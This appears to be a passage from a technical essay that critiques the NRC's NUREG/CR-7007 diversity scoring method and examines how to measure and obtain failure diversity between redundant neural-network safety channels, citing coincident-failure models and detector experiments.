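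Ticking a second criterion can be enough to pass. If the designer chooses different technologies and a different underlying mechanism, the score rises by 30 to 273, or 1.01. Neither choice requires different signals, so the two systems could read the same sensors, and one false reading could keep both from acting.

Other rules have smaller effects. Using different design companies also earns credit for different designers and testers, for a total of 48 points, or 0.18. Using different functions or mechanisms also earns credit for different algorithms, as in the existing protection system. Functional and signal diversity never receive inherent credit, so designers must choose them deliberately.

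Charles Brown, another member of the subcommittee, worried that the rules might count the same advantage twice. Waterman answered that an analogue system has no software. Without credit for software diversity, it would score too low against a digital system, although the two could hardly share a software fault. This is a good reason for the software credit when one system is analogue but a weaker one when both are digital. It also doesn't explain the 48 points for human diversity, because one company can build both analogue and digital equipment, and the same engineers might write the requirements for both.

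Wood and colleagues tell designers to check that every inherent difference exists. The analyst can cancel the credit for one that doesn't by typing another character in the box for intentional credit. An analyst who skips the check keeps the points, so a careless analysis can score higher than a careful one.

### Errors in the published appendix

The appendix contains several inconsistencies, some of which can change a result. It gives three values for the divisor: 271 in the formula for the score, 259 in the sentence before it, and 286 in the spreadsheet instructions. Waterman told the subcommittee that the average had moved up and down as he corrected his data, so 259 and 286 are probably left over from other versions. The difference matters most for a design near the threshold. The design with two ticks and 273 points scores 1.05 with a divisor of 259, 1.01 with 271 and 0.95 with 286.

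The number of reference strategies also varies. One paragraph gives 16, the next gives 15, and one set of tallies in the text adds up to 14. The chart of scores shows 15, but the appendix records 16 uses of each of three criteria: different quantities sensed by different physical effects, different purpose or means of actuation, and different algorithms. That would require at least 16 strategies if each strategy counts once.

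The published counts can be used to check the mean. Multiplying each count by the points for that criterion, with inherent credit for different architectures, gives a total of about 4,341 points. The mean is then 271 if there were 16 strategies, or 289 if there were 15. The tally therefore probably covered 16 strategies, which would make the attribute weights slightly too high because their formula divides by 15. This would not affect normalised scores, since the mean would be too high in the same proportion. But if there were 15 strategies and the counts were otherwise right, the divisor should be close to 289, and the ATWS system's score would drop from 1.07 to about 1.00.

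Two of the printed spreadsheet formulas are wrong. The formula for cell G29, which scores different designers or programmers, uses the weight for different companies, so it awards 0.4 instead of 0.2. The formula for cell G42 should add up the software criteria but adds up the human ones. Together, these errors greatly overstate human diversity. An analyst who copied the formulas would get 127 points instead of 48 for ticking only "different design companies", and no points for ticking only the software criteria, even all of them. The worked example has the correct values, so the mistakes don't affect the published results. The NRC also released a ready-made spreadsheet, which may not contain them.

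The manufacturer weight of 0.250 looks doubtful for another reason. The formula assumes that one design can satisfy all four manufacturer criteria, but two systems can't have both the same maker and different makers unless the analyst compares separate parts of them. Waterman told the subcommittee that these criteria were mutually exclusive and that he had set the number of usable criteria to one. The published counts are consistent with this, since they add up to 15. With one usable criterion, the manufacturer weight would be 15 / 15 = 1.000 and the mean would rise to about 287. "Different technologies" alone would then score 0.95 instead of 0.90.

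### Frequency as evidence of effectiveness

The attribute weights are based on the assumption that engineers tend to use what works. Wood and colleagues argue that the reference strategies reflect experience with past failures and judgement about possible ones, and that designs improve over time.

Bley said the figures showed what people had tried, but he had "real trouble seeing how that relates to any measure of goodness or effectiveness". Waterman replied that plant operators would have replaced diverse systems that did not work. But he had just observed that such systems exist for unusual accidents and seldom have to respond to anything. Operators who rarely see the systems in action have little chance to learn which ones are ineffective, and so little reason to replace them.

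The counts for design diversity also cast doubt on the assumption that frequency indicates effectiveness. Nine strategies used different architectures, while only three used different technologies and three used different approaches. Under the assumption, different architectures would be the best choice, but Preckshot ranked it last. John Stetkar, a subcommittee member, raised this discrepancy, and Waterman attributed it to cost, since a completely different technology may be unaffordable. This is plausible, but cost may also explain why designers prefer some attributes to others, and the method treats those preferences as evidence of effectiveness.

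The reference group contains only strategies that used diversity on purpose, so it can't show whether these strategies suffered fewer shared failures than designs that relied on careful development alone. The excluded NASA and aviation designs would have been the natural comparison, since NUREG/CR-7007 says they relied on mature development processes. Sergio Guarro, a consultant to the subcommittee, warned against mixing industries that understand diversity well with others that barely consider it. Waterman and Wood answered that they had removed the industries with the least comparable constraints. A later NRC study gives them some support. According to Nuclear Plant Journal (2019), it found no other high-consequence industry directly analogous to nuclear power, although most of the ways those industries used diversity were comparable.

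Myron Hecht, the subcommittee's other consultant, asked why the weights did not come from records of actual defects. Waterman said that nobody had compiled the relevant data when the research began. Wood added that engineers usually respond to known defects by improving the design, and that diversity protects against faults nobody has seen yet. This is a fair reason not to rely on defect records alone, but it also makes frequency of use a poor substitute, because past designers had not seen those faults either.

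### Ranks as measurements

Preckshot's rankings order the criteria but don't measure how much better one is than another. The criterion weights assume equal steps between ranks, which creates trade-offs that the rankings don't support. For signal diversity, the second and third criteria together count as much as the first (0.333 + 0.167 = 0.500). For software diversity, different timing and a different runtime environment have a combined weight of 0.5, which is more than the 0.4 for different algorithms.

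The number of criteria in an attribute also affects the weights. The top criterion has a weight of 0.5 in an attribute with three criteria and 0.4 in one with four. Guarro called this difference somewhat artificial, and Waterman agreed. Brown was concerned that some of the rankings themselves might be wrong. He thought different microprocessor architectures might deserve about as much credit as different approaches within a technology, because the chips can fail in different ways.

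Wood and colleagues reply that nobody had revised the rankings since 1994, and that differences in weights are acceptable if the method treats every design alike. The lack of revision is poor evidence that the order is right, because plants have had so few opportunities to test it. Consistent treatment does help reviewers reach the same answer, which was one of Waterman's main aims, but it does not correct a mistaken weight.

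Wood told the subcommittee that sensitivity studies on the weights would be useful, but Appendix A contains none. The published counts are enough for a rough study. The table below compares the published scores with scores under two alternative weightings. The first gives every attribute the same weight. The second keeps the published attribute weights but makes each criterion worth half as much as the one above it. The mean changes with the weights. The calculation assumes 16 reference strategies because that number reproduces the published mean.

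| Design | Published weights | Equal attribute weights | Criterion weights that halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing protection system | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Analogue backup | 1.28 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| ATWS system | 1.07 | 1.09 | 1.00 |
| Only "different technologies" ticked | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Full credit for functional, human, signal and software diversity, none for the rest | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

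The scores barely change when the frequency data are removed from the attribute weights. A main reason is that the mean moves in the same direction as the individual scores. The result fits a warning from Bley, who had seen a method for estimating human error give nearly the same answer whatever people put into it. Waterman had similarly noticed that correcting his data changed the weights but hardly changed how the strategies compared.

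For these five designs, the exact weights matter less than one might expect from the subcommittee's debate, although they can decide a case near the threshold. The choice of which boxes to tick, including the inherent ones, has a much larger effect. More extreme weights could change the results, for instance if an analyst gave no credit to attributes that have no bearing on the failure being considered.

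### Adding up unlike protections

Because the score is a sum, a high score on one attribute can offset a complete lack of diversity in another. Suppose two systems have full credit for functional, human, signal and software diversity but use the same technology, manufacturer and processor. They score 60.0 + 68.3 + 86.7 + 73.3, or about 288, which gives a normalised score of 1.06, even though a design fault in the shared processor could disable both.

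The calculation treats the attributes as largely independent. Wood and colleagues justify this by saying that each attribute addresses particular failures that the others generally can't address as well, so they don't require the seven weights to add up to 1. But if each attribute protects against different failures, a designer should not be able to replace one with another. Their argument therefore favors covering every relevant attribute over adding them into a single total. The rules for inherent credit also conflict with independence, because one design choice can earn points under four other attributes. Waterman conceded to the subcommittee that the assumption of independence "isn't totally true".

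Hecht gave an example of a design earning points without gaining protection. Two versions of a program, one in Ada and one in C, take their settings from the same database, so if a setting is wrong, both use the wrong value. Using different languages could raise the design's score above the threshold without reducing the risk from that fault. Waterman himself gave a similar example, in which programmers implement the same mistaken requirements in two languages.

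Stetkar objected to fixed weights for the same reason. If engineers conclude that only three attributes would help against a particular failure, those three should have all the weight. He compared the problem with human reliability analysis, where the importance of time pressure or written procedures depends on the situation. Fixed weights are easier to apply consistently, but they can't reflect such differences. George Apostolakis, who chaired the meeting, suggested that a better way to set the weights was the analytic hierarchy process, in which experts compare options in a structured way. The final report kept Waterman's formula.

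As a safeguard beyond the score, NUREG/CR-7007 requires the analyst to justify every attribute and criterion in the design. The chosen attributes should address the failures postulated in the earlier analysis. If these include a processor failure, the design should include diversity in logic processing, whatever its total score. A reviewer who enforced this instruction would reject the pair with the shared processor and would ask how using two programming languages would protect against a wrong setting.

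However, the spreadsheet has no place to enter the postulated failure, so two designs can receive the same score when only one of them addresses that failure. Hecht compared the score to a credit score and warned that people find a single number compelling. Wood agreed that the score should inform a decision but not be its only basis, and described the method as a systematic way to make a comparison that is still subjective. Waterman called the weights "subjectivity hidden underneath quantification".

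Branch Technical Position 7-19 warns against relying on the score alone but still lists the report among its references. In a reply to public comments, NRC staff cited that listing as a sign that their guidance already takes account of international experience.

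## Measuring how often two channels fail together

NUREG/CR-7007 scores two systems on the differences in how engineers build them. With neural networks, engineers can directly measure the coincident failures that those differences are meant to prevent.

### Five measures from one test

Suppose two networks look for obstacles in 10,000 scenes, each containing one obstacle. Each network misses 200 obstacles, including 50 that both miss. Exactly one network fails in 300 scenes, and both succeed in the other 9,650.

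| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coincident failure rate | 50 / 10,000 | 0.5% |
| Rate expected under independence | 0.02 × 0.02 | 0.04% |
| Ratio to independence | 0.5% / 0.04% | 12.5 |
| Correlation of failures | (0.005 − 0.0004) / (0.02 × 0.98) | 0.23 |
| Error consistency | (0.97 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) | 0.23 |

The coincident failure rate is the share of scenes in which both channels fail. If either channel alone can apply the brakes, this is also the rate at which the pair misses an obstacle, so it is the figure to use in a safety argument. The other measures help explain this rate.

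*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) defines the dependency factor as the actual rate at which both channels fail together divided by the rate expected if they failed independently. A value of 1 means independence, and a value below 1 means that the channels fail together less often than chance would predict. In the example, the second network misses 2% of all obstacles but 25% of those the first misses, so the dependency factor is 12.5.

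The highest possible ratio depends on the failure rates. Two copies of a network that misses 2% of obstacles have a ratio of 50, while two copies of one that misses 10% have a ratio of 10. A ratio of 10 can therefore mean either partial overlap or no diversity.

Correlation rescales the same excess so that 0 means the channels fail independently and 1 means they fail in exactly the same scenes. The general formula divides the excess by √(p_A(1 − p_A) × p_B(1 − p_B)), where p_A and p_B are the two channels' failure rates.

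Error consistency starts from agreement, meaning the share of scenes in which both channels are right or both are wrong. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used it to compare image classifiers with each other and with people. Accurate classifiers agree on most images simply because both are usually right. Two independent networks that are each 98% accurate would agree on 0.98² + 0.02², or 96.08%, of scenes. Error consistency subtracts this chance agreement:

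κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For two equally accurate classifiers, κ can be interpreted as the share of responses that one would have to copy from the other, while responding independently on the rest, to produce the observed overlap (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*). In the example, that share is 23%.

When the accuracies differ, κ can be low even if the second channel is useless as a backup. Suppose A misses 1% of obstacles and B misses 10%, including every one that A misses. Then κ is only 0.17 and the correlation 0.30. κ is 0 if exactly one classifier makes no errors in the test, and undefined if neither makes any.

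Klein and colleagues also show how uncertain κ can be. They resample the test results many times with replacement, recalculate κ each time, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the values. In their simulations, this range was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials. With few trials and nearly perfect classifiers, estimates of κ also tended to be too low. Safety channels should be nearly perfect, so a small test is likely to make them look more independent than they are.

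With more than two channels, engineers can count the inputs on which at least two fail and compare that count with the number expected if failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a well-known 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson and found 429 such inputs, compared with about 115 expected under independence. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) makes the same comparison for the whole distribution of how many models fail on each input, from none to all.

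### Why disagreement is a poor measure

It is tempting to count how often two networks give different outputs, because this requires no labels. But the disagreement rate mixes accuracy with diversity. For a yes-or-no task, it equals

p_A + p_B − 2 × (coincident failure rate).

Suppose the networks in one pair each miss 10% of obstacles, and both miss the same obstacle in 5% of scenes, so they disagree in 10% of scenes. In another pair, each network misses 1% and they never miss the same obstacle, so they disagree in 2% of scenes. Ranking the pairs by disagreement would favour the first, even though it is the only pair whose networks fail together.

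When there are more than two possible answers, the two networks can both be wrong but give different answers. A system that compares their outputs can detect this disagreement and slow the vehicle, but it can't detect a shared wrong answer. Identical errors are therefore worth recording separately. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites two studies in which language models from different providers chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

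### Why independent development is not enough

Two teams that never communicate may still produce versions that fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are difficult for everyone. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modelled this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Their model considers all the programs that developers might write to a given specification, some more likely than others. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the probability that a program drawn at random from this population will fail on x. The model represents independent development by drawing each version separately.

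For any one input, the two draws fail independently, so the probability that both fail is θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs, weighted by how often they occur, gives

P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the probability that both versions would fail if their failures were independent. The variance can't be negative, so versions developed this way fail together at least that often. They fail together exactly that often only if every input is equally difficult.

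Suppose 90% of scenes are easy, with a miss probability of 0.001, and 10% are hard, with a miss probability of 0.1. Each channel then misses 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109, or 1.09%, of obstacles. If the channels were independent, both would miss 0.0109², or about 0.012%. The actual rate is

0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.0010009,

or about 0.10%, which is 8.4 times higher. When one channel misses an obstacle, the scene is probably a hard one: about 92% of misses occur in hard scenes. In those scenes, the other channel misses 10% of obstacles instead of its usual 1%.

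Adding more versions helps less than it would if the versions failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee assumed a plausible spread of difficulty among inputs, for programs that failed on average twice in 10,000 inputs. In their model, a majority vote among five versions reduced the failure rate about a hundredfold, whereas with independent failures the reduction would have been more than a hundred thousandfold. Reaching a failure rate below one in a billion took 17 versions, compared with five if failures were independent.

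Majority voting can make failure more likely on inputs that most networks get wrong. If 60% of the possible networks miss a certain obstacle, a majority of three will miss it 65% of the time, and the figure approaches 100% as engineers add networks.

For ordinary software, nobody can measure θ directly, because that would require many independently written programs. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) concluded that the model helps to explain coincident failures but can't predict them for a new system. Neural networks are easier to study because engineers can train 50 networks from different random starts and record the share that fail on each scene. That share estimates θ for one training method and one set of training data.

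People may not be able to tell which scenes are difficult by looking at them. *Ecosystem-level Analysis* found that images that every model in a group had misclassified did not appear harder for people. θ therefore depends on what is doing the task as well as on the input.

The model also describes an average over possible pairs, and a particular pair may do better or worse. For two finished channels, the coincident failure rate is the product of their failure rates plus the covariance of their actual failures, which can be negative. Bishop describes an experiment on reactor protection programs in which some pairs of faults coincided far more often than independence predicted and others far less. In some of the pairs that coincided less, one fault could only produce a wrong 1 and the other only a wrong 0, so the programs were never wrong at the same time. Similarly, a detector that only gives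 false alarms and one that only misses obstacles would never fail on the same scene.

### When different methods find different inputs hard

In the Eckhardt-Lee model, both versions come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed each version to come from a different development method, with its own difficulty function. The formula becomes

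P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and the versions then fail together less often than they would if they failed independently.

In the obstacle example, how often both channels fail together depends heavily on the share of scenes that are hard for both. The table below varies only that share. In every row, 10% of scenes are hard for each channel, and each channel misses 1.09% of obstacles overall.

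| Scenes hard for both channels | Both miss | Ratio to independence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.100% | 8.4 |
| 5% | 0.051% | 4.3 |
| 1% | 0.012% | 1.0 |
| None | 0.002% | 0.2 |

For the channels to fail together only as often as independence predicts, they can share only one in ten of their hard scenes. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023), which applies the model to neural networks, states that different difficulty functions will make failures negatively correlated. This claim is too strong, because in the second row the difficulty functions differ on a tenth of all scenes, yet the channels fail together 4.3 times as often as independence predicts.

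*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) shows that the covariance can't be negative if one underlying difficulty makes failure more likely for both channels. The paper considers AI systems that write software and others that check it, but the argument is general. It applies, for example, to two camera networks when the underlying difficulty is darkness. Two channels can fail together less often than independent channels would only if something that makes the task harder for one makes it easier for the other. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming this in a real application.

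Each method also has to be accurate enough on its own. Suppose an engineer pairs one of the networks above with a cruder detector that misses 10% of obstacles in every kind of scene. The two fail independently, so the ratio is 1. But the share of obstacles that both miss is 0.0109 × 0.1, or 0.109%, slightly more than the 0.100% for two networks made by the same method. An engineer who chose the pair with the lowest ratio would therefore get the worse system.

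Littlewood and Miller proved that if a system needs only one of several channels to work, developers should, other things being equal, use every available method and spread the versions among the methods as evenly as possible. With five channels and three methods, for example, a split of two, two and one is better than three, one and one. They found no such simple rule for majority votes among three channels. Littlewood and colleagues note that mixing methods can make a majority vote less reliable.

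### Counting shared errors in object detection

Before applying any of these measures, engineers have to decide what counts as one failure. Suppose two detectors each miss a pedestrian in 2% of scenes, independently of each other, and the vehicle brakes if a detector reports anything. In 80% of scenes both detectors also see a car, so missing the pedestrian doesn't affect the output. If a failure means a scene where a detector's output wrongly leaves the brakes off, each detector fails in 0.4% of scenes and both fail in 0.008%, five times the rate expected if the failures were independent. The detectors have no weakness in common, but the same cars hide the errors of both. Bishop traced some of the dependence between the reactor programs to this kind of masking.

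Counting failures by image causes a different problem when a detector must find every object. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, consider an image with a person, a bicycle and a dog. Two detectors both find the person, only one finds the bicycle, and neither finds the dog. Counting by image records a failure for each detector and misses their different results on the bicycle. Nagao and Machida therefore use two metrics that count individual objects.

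The calculation starts with a list of the real objects and any false detections in each image. A detector is wrong on an item if it misses a real object or makes a false detection. Coverage (Cov_OD) is 1 minus the share of listed items on which every detector is wrong, averaged over all images. Certainty (Cer_OD) is 1 minus the share on which at least one detector is wrong. In the example, coverage is 2/3 and certainty is 1/3. Coverage is the best result any method of combining the detectors could achieve, and certainty is the worst.

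The metrics were tested on 2,000 images per camera from CARLA, a driving simulator. In one experiment, up to five different detection models processed the same camera view. In the other, a single model processed views from up to five cameras, mounted 30 cm apart.

| Number of versions | Different models: coverage | Different models: certainty | Different cameras: coverage | Different cameras: certainty |
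|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.806 |
| 2 | 0.904 | 0.725 | 0.845 | 0.767 |
| 3 | 0.932 | 0.700 | 0.867 | 0.739 |
| 5 | 0.956 | 0.628 | 0.903 | 0.687 |

Adding a second model cut the share of errors that no detector corrected from 19.4% to 9.6%. Adding three more models reduced it only to 4.4%. Different cameras helped less, perhaps because the same model interpreted very similar views.

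Coverage is an upper limit, and the voting methods fell well short of it. Nagao and Machida calculated mean average precision (mAP), a standard accuracy score that penalises both missed objects and false detections. With five cameras, coverage rose to 0.903, but mAP fell from 0.522 to 0.387 or less, depending on the voting method. The outer cameras were at a disadvantage because the test used the objects visible from the centre as the right answers. With different models, the best mAP was 0.609, from four models and a vote that required at least half to agree, compared with 0.588 for the best single model.

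Nagao and Machida then tested all 21 pairs from a pool of seven models. They did not compare how often both models in a pair were wrong with the rate expected if their errors were independent, but their figures allow a rough comparison. The two models' error rates add up to the share of items on which both are wrong plus the share on which at least one is wrong. The joint error rate expected under independence is the product of the two error rates. For a given sum, that product is largest when the rates are equal, so assuming equal rates gives a minimum for the ratio of the observed joint error rate to the expected one.

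| Pair | Both wrong | At least one wrong | Ratio to independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS and SSD | 7.1% | 32.2% | at least 1.8 |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 9.6% | 27.5% | at least 2.8 |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 14.5% | 23.2% | at least 4.1 |
| SSD and YOLOv5n | 15.8% | 29.8% | at least 3.0 |

The minimum is at least 1.8 for every pair. Images with nothing to detect count as correct for both detectors, so they may account for some of the excess. Two versions of YOLO, a family of closely related detectors, have the highest minimum. But SSD and YOLOv5n, which have different architectures, have the lowest coverage. SSD had the lowest mAP of the five models that Nagao and Machida scored individually, so its low accuracy probably explains part of the result. Coverage alone can't distinguish a weak detector from a lack of diversity.

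The metrics also give equal weight to a missed pedestrian and a false detection, and to a distant parked car and a child in front of the vehicle. To assess an emergency brake, engineers would need to count misses and false alarms separately, and only for objects that matter for braking. Nagao and Machida acknowledge that they used one simulated data set, seven models and three voting methods.

### How many scenes are enough

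These experiments can compare pairs because the detectors make many mistakes. An engineer making a safety argument may need to show that both channels miss an obstacle less than once in 100,000 scenes, and a good pair might produce no coincident failures in the entire test.

If both channels fail in the same scene at a rate of p, the probability of seeing no coincident failure in n independent scenes is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a rate of p or higher with 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 5%, which requires about 3/p scenes. For a rate of one in 100,000, that is about 300,000 scenes. A single coincident failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 474,000.

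If engineers could assume that the channels fail independently, they would only have to show that each one misses fewer than about one obstacle in 316. Roughly 950 scenes without a miss would be enough for each channel. This would cut the testing by more than 99%, but the Eckhardt-Lee model gives a strong reason not to assume independence.

Tests on this scale are possible for some systems. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in 1,000 requires about 4,600 demands without a failure, or about 46,000 for a rate below one in 10,000. They report that such a test was completed for the software-based protection system of Sizewell B, a British reactor.

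A vehicle can easily collect enough images, but few of them will be independent. A camera recording 30 frames per second produces 300,000 frames in less than three hours, and most are nearly identical to the one before. Each test scene must also contain an obstacle and have a reliable label, and the mix of scenes must match the conditions the vehicle will meet.

The result may not hold if that mix changes. Suppose the share of hard scenes in the earlier example rises from 10% to 30% in winter. The two similar channels now miss 0.30% of obstacles together instead of 0.10%, although neither network has changed. The ratio to independence falls from 8.4 to 3.2 because the product of the individual miss rates has risen by a larger factor. An engineer who watched only the ratio would wrongly conclude that the pair had improved.

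Engineers who test each type of scene separately can recalculate the overall rate of coincident failures for a new mix of scenes. This only works for types they have thought of and sampled, and scenes that seem easy still need enough testing to show that coincident failures are rare in them.

Retraining can also make the measurements out of date. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, retrained a network that detects attacks in computer traffic. Its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it misclassified 784 of the 170,603 test cases that it had previously got right. If another channel already failed on some of those cases, retraining would have created new coincident failures. Engineers therefore need to measure the pair again after each update.

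These difficulties help explain why lists of attributes remain attractive. An engineer can fill one in without test scenes and before anyone has trained a network. A list may also reveal protection against conditions that nobody sampled, for instance if the channels use different physical effects. Testing whether the listed differences reduce coincident failures is easier than testing whether a pair meets a target of one in 100,000, because engineers can compare many pairs on a few thousand difficult scenes, where failures are common enough to count.

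## Design, equipment and software diversity in neural networks

Three of the nuclear attributes, design, equipment and software, describe how engineers build a channel. In a conventional protection system, many systematic faults lie in one of these. A neural network can also be wrong because of what it has learned. Building networks differently reduces shared failures of this kind only if it changes which inputs they get wrong.

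### A learned channel and a simpler backup

Preckshot's top design criterion is "different technologies", such as analogue and digital, which he considered the clearest distinction between two subsystems. For a learned channel, the nearest equivalent is to pair it with a channel that involves no learning, such as a hand-written rule or a physical interlock like a bumper switch that cuts the motor on contact. On a strict reading of the nuclear text, the hand-written rule would not count as a different technology, because it is also software on a digital computer. But a fixed rule can't inherit gaps or wrong labels from training data, so the two channels share no learned faults.

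Bloomfield and colleagues tested a pairing of this kind on a self-driving golf cart. A YOLO network identified people and vehicles in camera images. A LiDAR sensor, which measures distance with laser pulses, sent data to a safety monitor that could override the controls if anything came too close. In a laboratory test, the engineers placed a panel with a picture of a car in front of the cart. The network often identified the panel as a bed, probably because of the white space around the picture.

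The LiDAR monitor only measures distance, so it doesn't need to tell a bed from a car. But it either missed an obstacle in the camera's blind spot or misjudged the distance to it, although it was meant partly to cover that blind spot. After the engineers moved the obstacle to where the LiDAR could detect it, the cart still braked later than it should have. The tests did not measure how often the network and the monitor failed together. The monitor's different sensor may also have mattered more than its lack of learning.

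"Different technologies" still deserves the top rank, but the argument for it is based on reasoning about faults rather than counts of failures. A hand-written program that looks for edges may miss the same pedestrian as a neural network if both are given the same dark image.

### Networks with different architectures

The lowest design criterion is "different architecture", which Preckshot explained as the "arrangement and connection of components". Machine learning engineers use "architecture" in almost the same sense. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image that respond to local patterns, while a transformer cuts the image into patches and relates every patch to every other.

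Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, studied 82 image classifiers to find out how much such differences matter. They paired each one with ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and tested the pairs on ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photographs. For each pair, they counted the photographs that exactly one network got right. Their main comparison includes only models with 74–78% accuracy, to keep differences in accuracy from dominating the result.

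The earlier formula for disagreement on a yes-or-no task also holds for this count, so rearranging it gives the share of photographs that both networks got wrong. The table lists this share, calculated from the published figures and an accuracy of 76.5% for ResNet-50. If the networks failed independently, both would be wrong on 5–6% of the photographs.

| Partner for ResNet-50 | Main difference | Exactly one right | Both wrong | Correlation of failures |
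|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, retrained | Random start | 8.5% | 19.4% | 0.77 |
| DenseNet-121 | Convolutional, different layout | 10.8% | 18.6% | 0.71 |
| Inception-V3 | Convolutional, different layout | 12.7% | 16.7% | 0.64 |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 14.7% | 17.1% | 0.60 |
| SimCLR | Training objective | 12.8% | 17.6% | 0.65 |
| ALIGN | Training objective and data | 23.0% | 12.5% | 0.37 |

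Two exact copies of ResNet-50 would both be wrong on 23.5% of the photographs. Training the second copy from a different random start cuts this to 19.4%. Replacing the second copy with Inception-V3, one of the best convolutional partners, cuts it by a further 2.7 percentage points, a smaller reduction than the new random start gave. ResNet-50 and Inception-V3 still fail together about three times as often as they would if their failures were independent. The transformer's failures are less correlated with ResNet-50's than Inception-V3's are, but the transformer is less accurate, so when it is paired with ResNet-50, both networks are wrong on slightly more photographs.

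The study does not isolate the effect of architecture, because a new architecture usually came with training settings to suit it. Some ImageNet labels are also debatable, and when a label is wrong, any two good networks appear to fail together. But all the networks were scored against the same labels, so the comparison between partners is more reliable than the absolute level of overlap.

### Different architecture or different approach?

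The middle design criterion is "different approaches within a technology", such as a microprocessor and a programmable logic chip. For different architectures, Wood and colleagues give the example of two kinds of microprocessor, the Pentium and the PowerPC. It is unclear from these examples which criterion a convolutional network paired with a transformer would meet, and the score depends heavily on that choice.

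Ticking only "different architectures" gives a normalised score of 0.06, while ticking only "different approaches" gives 0.83, mostly from inherent credit. But if one team trained both networks on one computer in the same week, most of the differences that earned the credit would not exist.

An applicant could argue that the networks are different approaches because one relates distant patches and the other filters local ones, which should lead to different mistakes. A reviewer could reply that both networks consist mostly of matrix multiplications, that similar optimisation procedures set their weights, and that they differ mainly in how the calculations connect, which is what Preckshot meant by architecture.

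The ImageNet figures support the reviewer's position. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues tested 16 convolutional networks with layouts different from ResNet-50's, and their failures correlate with ResNet-50's at 0.64 to 0.71. The transformer ViT-B/16 is just below this range, at 0.60, while DeiT-Tiny, a transformer trained partly by imitating another network, is within it, at 0.66.

Results for object detectors are similar. Nagao and Machida paired YOLOv8n, a convolutional detector, with six others. YOLOv8n and FCOS, which is also convolutional, are both wrong on 7.8% of items. YOLOv8n and RT-DETR, which adds a transformer to convolutional layers, are both wrong on 9.6%. By the same rough calculation as before, these pairs are wrong together at least 2.6 and 2.8 times as often, respectively, as they would be if their errors were independent. The ratio is at least 3.5 for RetinaNet, another convolutional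 detector, so the partial transformer falls between two convolutional partners. Differences in accuracy may explain some of this. A rule based on names would also be hard to apply to a hybrid such as RT-DETR.

*Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) compared convolutional networks and transformers on contour integration, the ability to join fragments of an outline into a shape. Among models trained only on ImageNet, the convolutional networks averaged 32.5% and the transformers 31.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. These averages give no sign that either type has an ability the other lacks, though the networks may still fail on different images.

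Larger differences between learning methods may matter more. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained several kinds of model to recognise objects in small photographs. Random forests and XGBoost, both built from decision trees, tended to fail on the same images as each other. The same was true of two fully connected networks, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, and of two convolutional networks. But the convolutional networks' failures correlated only weakly with those of every other method, including the fully connected networks. If these results hold more widely, two kinds of neural network may differ enough to count as different approaches.

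The results were different when the same methods predicted house prices from a table of numbers. The errors of every pair of methods were positively correlated, and the neural networks' errors were strongly correlated with those of linear regression, one of the simplest methods. So whether two methods are diverse depends partly on the task.

Li and colleagues used only 2,000 training images and 500 test images and did not try to maximise accuracy. The correlation may be weak partly because the other methods failed on many images that were easy for the convolutional networks.

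A neural network and a set of decision trees can reasonably be considered different approaches if both perform well on the task. This is more likely with tables of sensor readings than with camera images. A convolutional network and a transformer are better treated as only different architectures until a test on the intended task shows that they rarely fail together.

### Processors, compilers and numerical precision

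The equipment criteria are easier to translate, because neural networks also run on chips that companies design and sell.

| Nuclear criterion | Example for neural networks |
|---|---|
| Different makers, different designs | A graphics processor from one company and a programmable logic chip from another |
| Same maker, different designs | A graphics processor and a dedicated AI accelerator from one company |
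| Different makers, same design | One chip design on boards from two suppliers |
| Same maker, different versions | Two revisions of one accelerator board |
| Different processing architectures | A graphics processor and a programmable logic chip |
| Versions of one processing architecture | Two generations of graphics processor |
| Different component integration | Different circuit boards around the processor |
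| Different data flow | Different connections between processor and memory |

All of these can help if a chip has a design flaw, a driver crashes or a circuit multiplies incorrectly. Preckshot called a different processor architecture "a very powerful sort of diversity" because engineers must then use different compilers and other support programs. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular chip. If one compiler mistranslates part of a network, a channel that uses another compiler should not have the same fault. The nuclear ranking of these criteria still makes sense for faults of this kind.

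Running a neural network on different equipment doesn't change what it has learned. A trained network is a fixed formula, so the same input gives the same output on any working chip, apart from rounding. In *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, Doran and Reif (2020) presented the same image to a trained network 10,000 times and got the same result every time.

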